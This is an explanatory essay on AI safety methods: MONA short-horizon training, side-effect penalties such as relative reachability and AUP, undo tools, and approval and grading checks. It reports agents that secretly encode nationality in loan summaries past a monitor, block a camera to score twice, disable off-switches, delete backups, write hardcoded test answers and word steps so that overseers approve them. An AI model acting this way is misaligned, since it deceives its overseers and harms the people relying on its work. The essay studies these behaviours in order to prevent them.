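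0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4

Ordinary training raised the model's score well past 0.4, to nearly perfect, while the monitor's penalties stayed below 0.002 out of 1. The model had learned to signal nationality through the tone of the summary. In one case, a Welsh applicant earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113, and the summary described her finances favorably. When the researchers changed only her nationality to English, the new summary stressed how little money she had left. Across the data, such changes sharply reduced the ordinary model's score but made no real difference to the model trained with MONA, which scored about 0.4.

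The monitor may not have caused the hiding. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, but the ordinary model still conveyed it only through tone. They suspect the original model was already reluctant to mention nationality openly.

A further experiment, in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, was inconclusive. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried this, using signals such as an opening bid of 0.0001 or 0.01, depending on how much they could afford. But they always went back to bidding up to their limits, as they also did under MONA, so MONA had no lasting collusion to prevent.

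### The camera at other horizons

In the third task, a simulated agent on a 4-by-4 grid can push two boxes into a hole in view of a camera. It earns 1 point for each box that drops into the hole and loses 0.01 points for each step, up to 50 steps. The episode ends when the camera detects a box dropping, so an honest agent scores only once. An agent that first blocks the camera's view with a box can push in both.

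For the overseer's approval, the researchers calculated how well each position would turn out for an agent that pushes in only one box. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, gives the final results from data that the researchers released for a version with a small neural network:

| Behavior after training | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks the camera and scores twice | 91.5% | 0.0% |
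| Pushes in one box, as intended | 7.7% | 99.9% |
| Fails | 0.7% | 0.1% |

MONA also worked when the researchers started with an agent that always blocked the camera. The agent unlearned the trick, so the method can correct this behavior as well as prevent it.

The researchers also tried horizons between one step and the whole episode. In these cases, the agent adds up its rewards over the next several steps, plus the overseer's approval at the end. This resembles the fix for truncated training runs, which adds an estimated value for the last state, but here the estimate comes from the overseer instead of the agent's experience.

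With perfect approval, a horizon of one step is enough to finish the task, and a longer horizon makes the agent more likely to block the camera. The safe middle range of horizons appears when the researchers add random errors to the approval, because a somewhat longer horizon lets the agent make up for those errors. With no approval, the agent needs a longer horizon to finish the task, but it blocks the camera less often than an agent with very unreliable approval.

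The longest safe horizon depends on how hard the trick is. In another version, the agent needed one, two or three boxes to block the camera, and the more it needed, the longer its horizon could be before it started cheating. A developer who doesn't know what tricks are possible can't work out this limit in advance and has to guess cautiously.

Looking further ahead doesn't always earn an agent more reward. *MONA* gives an artificial example in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 points and one that looks two steps ahead ends with −91. The one-step agent does better because the choice that looks best immediately also happens to be the best in the long run.

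### What the overseer has to foresee

In all three tasks, the trick earns its reward before the episode ends. The tasks test whether an agent will prepare for a later reward, which is the concern about power-seeking. None of them includes a loss that appears only after the episode, like the missing backups, so they provide little direct evidence about neglect.

MONA can discourage such neglect if the overseer expects the loss. Suppose the website agent again has to choose between deleting the 50-gigabyte folder and copying it first, which reduces the value of the day's work by 4 points. If the firm later needs the folder and it is gone, the firm loses 1,000 points. An overseer who gives the firm's future full weight will rate the two actions according to what the overseer believes about the folder:

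| What the overseer believes | Chance that the firm will need the folder | Rating for deleting, compared with copying |
|---|---|---|
| It holds the only backups, and disks sometimes fail | 10% | −96 |
| It holds the only backups, but disks almost never fail | 0.1% | +3 |
| It holds old log files | 0% | +4 |

The agent copies the folder for the first overseer and deletes it for the other two, although the folder and the disk are the same in each case. It switches between the two actions at a chance of 0.4 percent. Because the agent gains only from the rating, it has no reason to correct the second or third overseer, even if it knows what the folder holds. The neglect now comes from the overseer's limited foresight rather than the agent's objective.

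This is still an improvement when the overseer knows the subject well. An engineer who has seen disks fail can give the deletion a low rating immediately, whereas an agent that learns from outcomes needs episodes long enough to include a failure. The overseer can also reward caution, such as looking inside an unfamiliar folder, which a short-horizon agent may otherwise have no reason to do.

An overseer does not need perfect foresight if the agent can recover from the overseer's mistakes. In a discussion of *MONA*, one of the researchers gives the example of an agent booking a restaurant table. The overseer might carelessly approve a click on the "Menu" link. At the next step, it can approve going back and then clicking "Book", so the agent wastes a little time but still finishes. The researcher also suggests showing the overseer the immediate result of each action to prevent simple errors.

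Neither of these helps much with the backups. The immediate result of the deletion is 50 gigabytes of free space, which looks like success. If the overseer recognizes the mistake at the next step, the deletion may be impossible to undo. Irreversible actions therefore need the most foresight, because the overseer has to judge them correctly before the agent acts.

The overseer's ratings also have to cover the right cases during training. In Carlsmith's proposal, people supply the foresight for a short-sighted assistant by judging each suggestion before acting on it. A model trained with MONA, however, may later work for a firm where nobody rates its steps. It will then do what it learned in training, and if no overseer marked it down for deleting backups, it may not have learned to avoid deleting them.

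### Approval that depends on the outcome

Seeing how each action turned out could improve the overseer's judgment, but if approval depends on the real outcome, the agent can again gain by arranging an outcome that looks good.

The researchers showed this with the loan task. They gave each summary to a separate copy of the model that was not in training, had it decide on the loan, and used the score for that decision as the approval, rather than asking for a judgment of the summary itself. The agent still looked only one step ahead, but it quickly learned to write summaries whose tone conveyed the applicant's nationality. The other copy used this hint in its decisions, though no one had taught it to.

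*MONA* arranges possible kinds of approval roughly from the safest to the least safe:

1. The overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves, and approves actions that would help them do it.
2. The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on.
3. The overseer relies on a better forecaster, such as a research team or a prediction market.
4. The overseer finishes the task, in a simulation or for real, and scores the result.
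5. The agent finishes the task in a simulation, and the overseer scores the result.
6. The agent finishes the task in the real world, and the overseer scores the result.

The first option is very restrictive, because the agent can do only what the overseer would know how to build on. The researchers expect the second will often be the right choice, since people can usually judge a plan more easily than they can invent one. The last amounts to ordinary training.

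An accurate forecast can still miss the damage if the manager asks the wrong question. Suppose the manager asks a prediction market whether they will be satisfied with the website at 5 p.m. Traders who know the backups were deleted will correctly answer yes, because the manager won't miss them by then. The manager needs to ask about the state of the firm next year, and to phrase the question so that a loss counts even if nobody has noticed it.

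The rule against using outcomes makes it hard for overseers to learn about backups, since people mostly learn from what has gone wrong before. A manager can safely learn from other firms' experience, because the agent's present action can't change it. Learning from the agent's own record brings the risk back. Suppose the agent has deleted large folders in a hundred jobs, each time delivering a working site by 5 p.m., and no disk has yet failed. The manager may come to approve of such deletions. The manager would still be making predictions, as the method requires, but those predictions would miss the same later harm as the scores do.

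### Good plans the overseer cannot recognize

An agent that relies on approval can do better than its overseer. Suppose an overseer can rate an action only by how well they would do afterward themselves:

| Action | Reward now | What the overseer would earn afterward | What the best plan would earn afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| C | 0 | 6 | 30 |

The overseer usually takes A out of habit, for a total of 12. A MONA agent takes B, for 13, because it compares the actions more carefully. *MONA* proves that with this kind of approval, an agent that optimizes perfectly always does at least as well as the overseer. If the approval reflected the best possible plan instead, the agent would find that plan.

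But here the agent rejects C, which an ordinarily trained agent would choose for its total of 30. The researchers compare this with a move by AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Move 37 of their second game looked like a blunder to leading players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would have rated it poorly, so a MONA agent would probably never have learned it.

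Outside games like Go, where a win is unambiguous, a high score for C might mean that the agent has found either a brilliant plan or a way to fool whoever keeps score, and the overseer can't tell which. The researchers would give up both possibilities once systems are far more capable than people. For the systems of early 2025, they thought MONA was probably unnecessary and recommended better monitoring first, because people could usually still detect the tricks and the damage was limited.

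The loss of performance matters less for neglect than it might seem, because an overseer can know that a firm needs its backups without understanding a brilliant plan. But the overseer still has to notice that the plan deletes the backups, which is harder if they don't understand the rest of it.

### Steps that only look good

MONA does not prevent tricks that fit within one step. In the coding task, the model sometimes wrote a program that recognized each test and returned the expected answer. MONA did not discourage this, though the penalty for long programs did. Many of the deletions reported since 2025 also took only one command, so MONA would have discouraged them only if an overseer had marked down that kind of command in training.

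Developers can make tricks harder to hide by rating smaller steps. If the website agent submits a 300-line setup script as one step, the overseer may miss the line that deletes the backups. If each command is a separate step, the deletion gets its own rating, but the overseer must give 300 ratings. The researchers advise making each step small enough that the overseer can judge it accurately and the agent can't do unacceptable harm within it. They don't know how small that is for a very capable agent.

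The agent also has a reason to make each step sound good. It may describe the backup folder as "unused files", which gets a better rating than the truth. *MONA*'s theorem allows for this, since the agent can gain by influencing present approval. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety plans, says that a highly powerful agent could still exploit approval, but that short-sighted training should leave much less room for gaming the score.

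One suggestion in the discussion of *MONA* is to have AI systems debate each step before a person rates it. One would argue for deleting the folder, and the other could point out that it holds the only backups. The debate could supply foresight the person lacks, if the critic knows about the backups and the person believes the critic. The person would also give lower ratings to steps they couldn't understand, even correct ones.

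The researchers say that "there are no guarantees", even with small steps and honest descriptions. Each step of a harmful plan might look like the best choice at the time. An agent could also have goals that differ from the reward it trained on, and use one action to commit itself to a longer plan. For example, it might write itself a note to keep its access to the server after the job is done. Training with MONA gives it no reward for doing so, but does not rule it out.

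### When a program learns to be the overseer

The camera experiment used an ideal overseer, because the researchers could calculate the right approval for every position. In most real jobs, nobody can calculate this, and a person can't rate millions of steps, so developers would probably train another model to predict the overseer's ratings. That model would make its own mistakes.

Heath tried this in the camera task. Two simple programs learned from examples, one to estimate how likely an action was to lead to the intended behavior and the other how likely it was to lead to cheating. The approval was the first estimate minus the second. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it pushed in one box as intended only 11.9 percent of the time, compared with 99.9 percent under the ideal overseer.

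That is weak evidence that a learned overseer is safe. The agent trained for 1,536 steps, while the original experiments used about a million, and an agent that mostly fails at the task has little chance to cheat. With longer training, it might learn the intended behavior or learn to block the camera. Most settings also had only one run. Heath suggests repeating the experiments at the original length, with several runs per setting.

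To test for neglect, researchers would also have to add something to the task that matters only after the episode, such as a box that somebody needs the next day, and vary how often the overseer's training examples show its loss. They could then measure how much training on later losses an overseer needs before the agent stops causing them.

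## Penalties for side effects, and ways to undo them

Under MONA, the website agent spares the backups only if the overseer knows what they are. Other researchers have tried to calculate a penalty for side effects automatically, so that nobody has to list everything worth protecting. Such a penalty can make the agent's total reward depend on the state it leaves at the deadline, even when the task reward does not.

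### A vase beside a conveyor belt

Suppose a robot has to cross a small room, and a vase stands in its way. It can walk around the vase, or save 5 points by pushing it onto a conveyor belt. The vase spends one step on each of the belt's two squares, then falls off the end and breaks. Until it falls, the robot can lift it back onto the floor. The room is a variation on a test in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018).

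If we ignore the robot's position, this world has four states: the vase is on the floor, on the first square, on the second square, or broken. The robot can reach any of the four until the vase breaks, after which only the broken state remains.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, reason that side effects matter because people may want something else done later in the same place. They add an extra reward to the agent's ordinary one:

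extra reward = β × D × average of γⁿ over possible future tasks

Here n is the number of steps the agent would need to complete a future task from its present state, and an impossible task adds zero reward. β sets the importance of future tasks, and γ is the discount factor. D is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ at earlier steps. The reward at the end works as a terminal value that designers don't have to write by hand.

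Let the four states be the goals of four future tasks, with γ = 0.9. If the vase is on the floor at the end, the goals are 0, 1, 2 and 3 steps away, and the average is 0.86. If the vase is broken, the average is 0.25. With β = 10, breaking the vase reduces the final reward by about 6 points, which is more than the 5 points the robot saves by pushing it.

A simpler reward for keeping every action reversible would fail on tasks that need irreversible actions. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of making an omelette. Breaking an egg loses the agent the whole reward for reversibility, so setting the kitchen on fire would not reduce its reward any further. The future-task reward would fall further after a fire, because a burnt kitchen rules out many more tasks than a broken egg does.

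### Damage already in motion

Suppose the robot pushes the vase, takes one more step and reaches its goal. The vase is on the belt's second square, still whole. The four goals are now 0, 1, 1 and 2 steps away, so the average is 0.90. The robot earns slightly more than it would for leaving the vase on the floor, although the vase is about to break. The formula assumes that somebody starts the next task immediately and can still lift the vase off.

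To count this damage, the method has to simulate what happens if the agent stops. Krakovna and colleagues' 2018 paper calls such a simulation an inaction rollout, and averages the values along it:

(1 − γ) × [V(now) + γ × V(after 1 idle step) + γ² × V(after 2 idle steps) + …]

V is the value of a state, here averaged over future tasks. When the vase is on the second square, V is 0.90 now and 0.25 from the next step on, so the rollout gives a value of about 0.32. When the vase is on the floor, the value stays at 0.86.

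However, the simulation discounts the future, so damage that appears after many idle steps counts for little. Some versions compare the two futures at a single later step, which is easier to compute but misses anything that happens afterward. If that step is nine steps away, the penalty misses damage at the end of a twelve-square belt.

The method can penalize the website agent's deletion of the backups without such a simulation, because the firm immediately loses the ability to restore its data, even if the disk doesn't fail for months. But if the agent switches off the nightly backup job instead, today's copies are still there at 5 p.m., and the harm grows as they go out of date. To penalize that, the method would need a model of the firm's server over the following weeks.

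### Two ways to measure a change

A penalty for change needs a baseline, which is the state used for comparison. Relative reachability, the measure in the 2018 paper, is the average loss in how easily the agent can reach each state:

penalty = average over states s of max(R(baseline, s) − R(now, s), 0)

R(x, s) is γⁿ, where n is the number of steps from x to s. Without discounting, it is 1 if the agent can reach s and 0 if it can't. Breaking the vase then carries a penalty of 0.75 relative to a baseline where the vase is intact, because the robot can no longer reach three of the four states.

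Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, use a set of auxiliary goals instead of states. The goals can be random. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue each one:

penalty = sum over auxiliary goals of |Q(action) − Q(doing nothing)|

Q is the largest total discounted reward the agent could still earn for that goal. AUP divides the penalty by the sum of the Q values for doing nothing, multiplies the result by a number λ, and subtracts the product from the task reward.

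In the room with the belt, take one auxiliary goal that pays 1 point for each step with the vase whole, and another that pays 1 point for each step with it broken. The totals with γ = 0.9 are:

| Auxiliary goal | Vase on the floor | Vase broken | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the vase whole | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Have the vase broken | 7.3 | 10 | 2.7 |

The penalty is 12.7. Dividing it by 17.3, the sum of the totals with the vase on the floor, gives about 0.73. With λ = 10, the robot loses more than 7 points for breaking the vase. AUP counts both the gain of 2.7 and the loss of 10, while relative reachability counts only losses.

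### Baselines and offsetting

Penalizing changes from the state at the start of the task gives the agent a reason to interfere with other people. If a conveyor belt is carrying sushi to a diner, for example, the agent takes the sushi off the belt, because the starting state can't be restored once the diner eats it. The basic future-task reward has the same flaw. Krakovna and colleagues correct it by giving the agent credit only for future tasks it could also have completed if it had done nothing during the current one. They replace γⁿ with γ^max(n, n′), where n′ is the number of steps the future task would take from the state that doing nothing leads to.

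Comparing the world with one in which the agent never acted prevents interference but can lead to offsetting, in which the agent undoes the benefit of its own task. Suppose the vase is already on the belt, and the robot earns a reward for lifting it off. If the robot had done nothing, the vase would be broken. Once the vase is on the floor, the robot needs three steps to break it, so relative reachability with γ = 0.9 gives a penalty of about 0.07 for every step the vase stays whole. The robot can collect its reward, then put the vase back on the belt to avoid further penalties. Without discounting, relative reachability gives no penalty here, because the robot could still break the vase at any time.

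AUP uses a stepwise baseline to avoid offsetting. It compares each action with doing nothing at that step, so it penalizes a rescue once and the robot gains nothing by reversing it. But the stepwise baseline also removes the incentive for useful clean-up. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) describe an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. A stepwise penalty with a rollout counts the broken vase when the agent opens the door, and closing the door doesn't reduce that penalty. Under AUP, closing the door could even bring a further penalty, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing.

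Krakovna and colleagues therefore prefer to compare outcomes with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing from the start, and to prevent harmful offsetting by rewarding every state in which the task remains done. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, object that many tasks have no clear finished state. They add that an agent that keeps earning reward after finishing has a reason to prevent its shutdown, and conclude that offsetting is still unsolved.

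Doing nothing can also be dangerous. If a self-driving car does nothing on a winding road, it crashes. Compared with a crash, spilling coffee on the seats adds no damage, so a penalty that uses doing nothing as its baseline would ignore the spill. Similarly, an agent that stops halfway through moving a database could lose data.

### Results in simulated worlds

In 2019, Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small grid worlds. In these worlds, the robot should not push a crate into a corner, bump into a person, disable its off-switch, put a rescued vase back on the belt, or stop a pallet that is on its way to somebody.

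| Method | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability, compared with never acting | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| AUP | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| AUP without simulating later steps | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP counting only losses | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |

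The off-switch result shows how much the simulation matters. The robot shuts down unless it disables the switch within two steps. If an auxiliary goal is worth 1 point for each step the robot runs, with γ = 0.996, the robot can earn 250 points by disabling the switch now, or 249 by idling for one step first. Comparing only one step therefore gives a change of 1. If the simulated robot keeps idling, it shuts down, and the change is close to 250.

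Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also pass all five tests if it used AUP's baseline and counted gains as AUP does. The 2018 paper supports part of this, since an agent using relative reachability with a stepwise baseline did not put the vase back.

When Krakovna and colleagues tested the future-task reward in worlds small enough to calculate it exactly, it prevented every side effect. Approximating the reward with a small neural network was less reliable. In the largest world, agents with the approximate reward still caused about one side effect per run, compared with three for agents with no extra reward.

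Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, applied AUP to SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states in which patterns of cells grow and die. They used a single, automatically generated auxiliary goal. On one task, AUP caused 39 percent as much damage as ordinary training while earning 11 percent more reward. On another, it reduced the damage by only about a quarter. When λ was too large, the agent stopped moving. SafeLife measures damage at the end of the run, so these figures exclude any later effects.

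### Keeping options open and keeping power

An agent that earns reward for being able to do many future tasks also earns reward for holding power. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, shows how close the two are. In Turner's model, an agent is unsure what people want until a person tells it the true goal. At each step, there is a probability p that this happens. Turner proves that until then, the agent does best by maximizing this sum, with a discount factor of (1 − p)γ:

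(1 − p) × average reward now + p × average of the best total still attainable

Both averages are over the goals the person might have. The second is essentially the measure of power in the theorems on keeping options open. The same reasoning that leads the agent not to break the vase also leads it to keep anything that might be useful for an unknown goal. Turner warns that an agent sharing a world with people might therefore prevent them from correcting it.

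A future-task reward can undo the protection of a short horizon. An agent with a deadline at step 6 refused to spend 20 points on computers that would start paying at step 7. If the future-task reward for having those computers on the last step is more than 20 points, the agent buys them.

A baseline removes part of this incentive. If the agent gets no credit for tasks it couldn't have done by default, getting access to new computers doesn't increase its reward. But it still has a reason to keep any access it would have had by default. If the firm automatically cancels all access at 5 p.m., the default includes losing that access, so the agent no longer has this reason to keep it.

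Penalties that count only losses don't discourage the agent from gaining power. In the off-switch test, a robot that avoids shutdown loses no abilities, so it receives no penalty. AUP's main advantage over these penalties is that it also penalizes gains, but it discourages helpful changes too. Lindner and colleagues note that an agent running a chemical plant should capture carbon dioxide if it can do so at no cost, and a penalty on all change would discourage this. If the penalty is based on the waste's weight, the agent may also prefer a small amount of toxic waste to a larger amount of harmless gas.

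Measuring people's options instead of the agent's doesn't fully solve the problem. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) describes a robot that earns reward for increasing a person's power. The robot opens boxes of switches, and each switch controls some part of the world. If a box holds ten switches and the person can use only four, the robot hands over those four and moves on to the next box, because handing over the rest would waste time. The robot ends up with more power than the person, although it may never use that power.

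Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proposes ranking the agent's objectives instead of adding them together. Deferring to people and keeping the off-switch usable rank above low impact, which is measured by a version of AUP, and the task reward comes last. Preserving options therefore can't justify disabling the switch. The guarantees are theoretical and assume that the agent learns each objective accurately.

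### Penalties for language-model agents

Nobody can list every state of a company's computers, so applying these penalties to language models requires a substitute. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, keep AUP's structure but replace the auxiliary goals with scores from several overseers, which can be smaller models. The main model rates each possible action for usefulness, and the system chooses the action with the highest value of

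usefulness − λ × sum over overseers of |score(action) − score(cautious action)|

The cautious action is a fallback that the designers assume to be harmless. After each action, the system adjusts λ:

new λ = old λ + η × (loss − target)

In the simplest case, the loss is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. η sets the size of each adjustment to λ. With η = 0.1 and a target of 10 percent, a violation raises λ by 0.09 and a safe action lowers it by 0.01.

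Overman and Bayati tried this on a text adventure game with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the main model and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as overseers. With a target of 15 percent, ethical violations fell from 21.5 to 12.7 percent and the reward stayed about the same. With a target of 5 percent, violations fell to 6.2 percent, but the reward fell by about a quarter. In a coding test, violations also stayed close to the targets, but the agent solved far fewer problems than without the penalty.

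The method also works when people report losses late. If every loss is reported within D actions, the delay adds at most D/(t + 1) to the proven limit on the average loss after t actions. With a delay of 30 actions, that is about 3 percentage points after 1,000 actions. This is useful for harms like missing backups, provided somebody eventually reports each one. The guarantee covers only the long-run average, so Overman and Bayati recommend separate monitoring for rare disasters.

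This penalty doesn't reward the agent for holding resources. But it depends on what the overseers can foresee, because they score the proposed action without simulating what follows. The formula counts differences in both directions, so an action that every overseer considers much better than the cautious action also gets a large penalty.

### Snapshots and undo

A snapshot is a saved copy of a system's state. If a firm takes one before each risky command, it can recover from a deletion that no penalty prevented. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates an agent's context, which developers can always roll back, from its changes to the world, which they can reverse only in part. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores both together from a checkpoint and keeps a record of the failed attempt so that the agent can try something else.

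Where no snapshot exists, a system can sometimes run a compensating action, such as cancelling a booking. *POLAR* (2026) describes two systems that work this way. SagaLLM prepares compensating actions when it plans the job and runs them in reverse order if the job fails. STRATUS has a separate undo agent that reverses changes when a measure of the system's condition gets worse. A silent deletion, such as the loss of a server's backups, might not trigger the undo agent because the server would still run normally.

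The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works on agents with lasting memory. Some of these works reverse only changes to the agent's own memory. Reversing outside effects, such as payments or deletions, was rarer still.

The option to undo an action can also expire. *NaSh* (2025) proposes that online services return instructions for undoing each action, along with a time limit. If one action triggers several others, the earliest time limit applies to all of them. Some services could reverse the action but not refund the payment. The undo feature doesn't help a firm that keeps snapshots for seven days and discovers the missing backups after a month.

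The limit also affects penalties. While a snapshot exists, deleting the backups is reversible, so a penalty based on reachability may be close to zero. The deletion becomes permanent when the snapshot expires, but by then the agent has passed its deadline. To capture that loss, the penalty calculation would have to simulate the expiry too.

Some harms can't be undone. A firm can delete a leaked password from a web page, but a thief who has seen it will still know it. Nobody can unsend an email after someone has acted on it, go back and give a patient a treatment they missed, or recover the week staff spent rebuilding records.

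Undo tools give an agent new access that it could misuse, although they don't reward it for gaining power. An agent that can restore snapshots may also be able to delete them, and an agent short of disk space has a reason to do so. The firm should therefore keep its snapshots where the agent can't change or delete them.

### Approval before irreversible actions

If a harm can't be undone, the firm has to intervene before the agent acts. A common standard for connecting models to tools lets the provider label a tool as read-only or destructive, and a firm could require a person to approve every use of a destructive tool. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) points out that the standard treats these labels only as advice. A destructive tool mislabelled as read-only would skip the approval step. POLAR is stricter and blocks calls that would be hard to reverse.

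OpenAI's confirmation policy succeeded in preventing destructive actions, which is good evidence that a model can learn when to stop and ask. It is weaker evidence that people will judge its requests well, since a manager who approves hundreds of harmless requests may approve a harmful one out of habit.

An agent may also fail to ask because it doesn't notice that an instruction is unclear. In *Small agents should know what their tools do*, some test tasks used a contact name that could refer to more than one person, and none of the trained models learned to ask which one the user meant.

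An approval rule gives the agent no extra reason to gain lasting power, because the rule doesn't make what the agent holds afterward more valuable. But as with MONA, the agent has a reason to make its requests sound safe.

### Checks in the grading, and later inspections

Developers can also grade what the agent did along the way. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, a program checks the record of the agent's actions to see whether the agent met the goal and whether it did anything unauthorized. Across 11 leading models, 15.2 percent of runs included an unauthorized side effect. The rate was 38.8 percent when the request was ambiguous and averaged 8.4 percent otherwise. It also differed by a factor of 4.7 between models that met the goal about equally often.

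If training uses such a check, even a short-horizon agent has a reason to avoid the side effect. For the website agent, the check could compare the server at noon and at 5 p.m. and subtract points for any missing folder that the agent didn't need to delete for the job. This should not make the agent seek power again as long as the check covers only changes made during the job.

The overseer should inspect later when damage takes longer to appear. If the agent's score stays open until Friday, a backup job that it switched off on Monday can still reduce the score. The overseer doesn't have to inspect every job. If the agent saves 4 points by neglecting the backups and the overseer inspects one job in ten, a penalty of more than 40 points is enough to outweigh the saving on average.

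But keeping the score open until Friday also extends the agent's horizon to Friday. The agent can then benefit from power that takes three days to build, and it may have an incentive to keep its access to the server so that it can influence the inspection.

The overseer can avoid some of this by testing for the later harm early. At 5 p.m., the firm could copy the server to an isolated machine, set the copy's clock ahead by a month, simulate a disk failure and see whether the data can be recovered. This is similar to the inaction rollout in the vase example, but for a real server. The agent still gets its final score the same evening, so its horizon hardly grows, but the score depends on whether the backups would have worked. The test covers only the failures that the overseer thinks to simulate.
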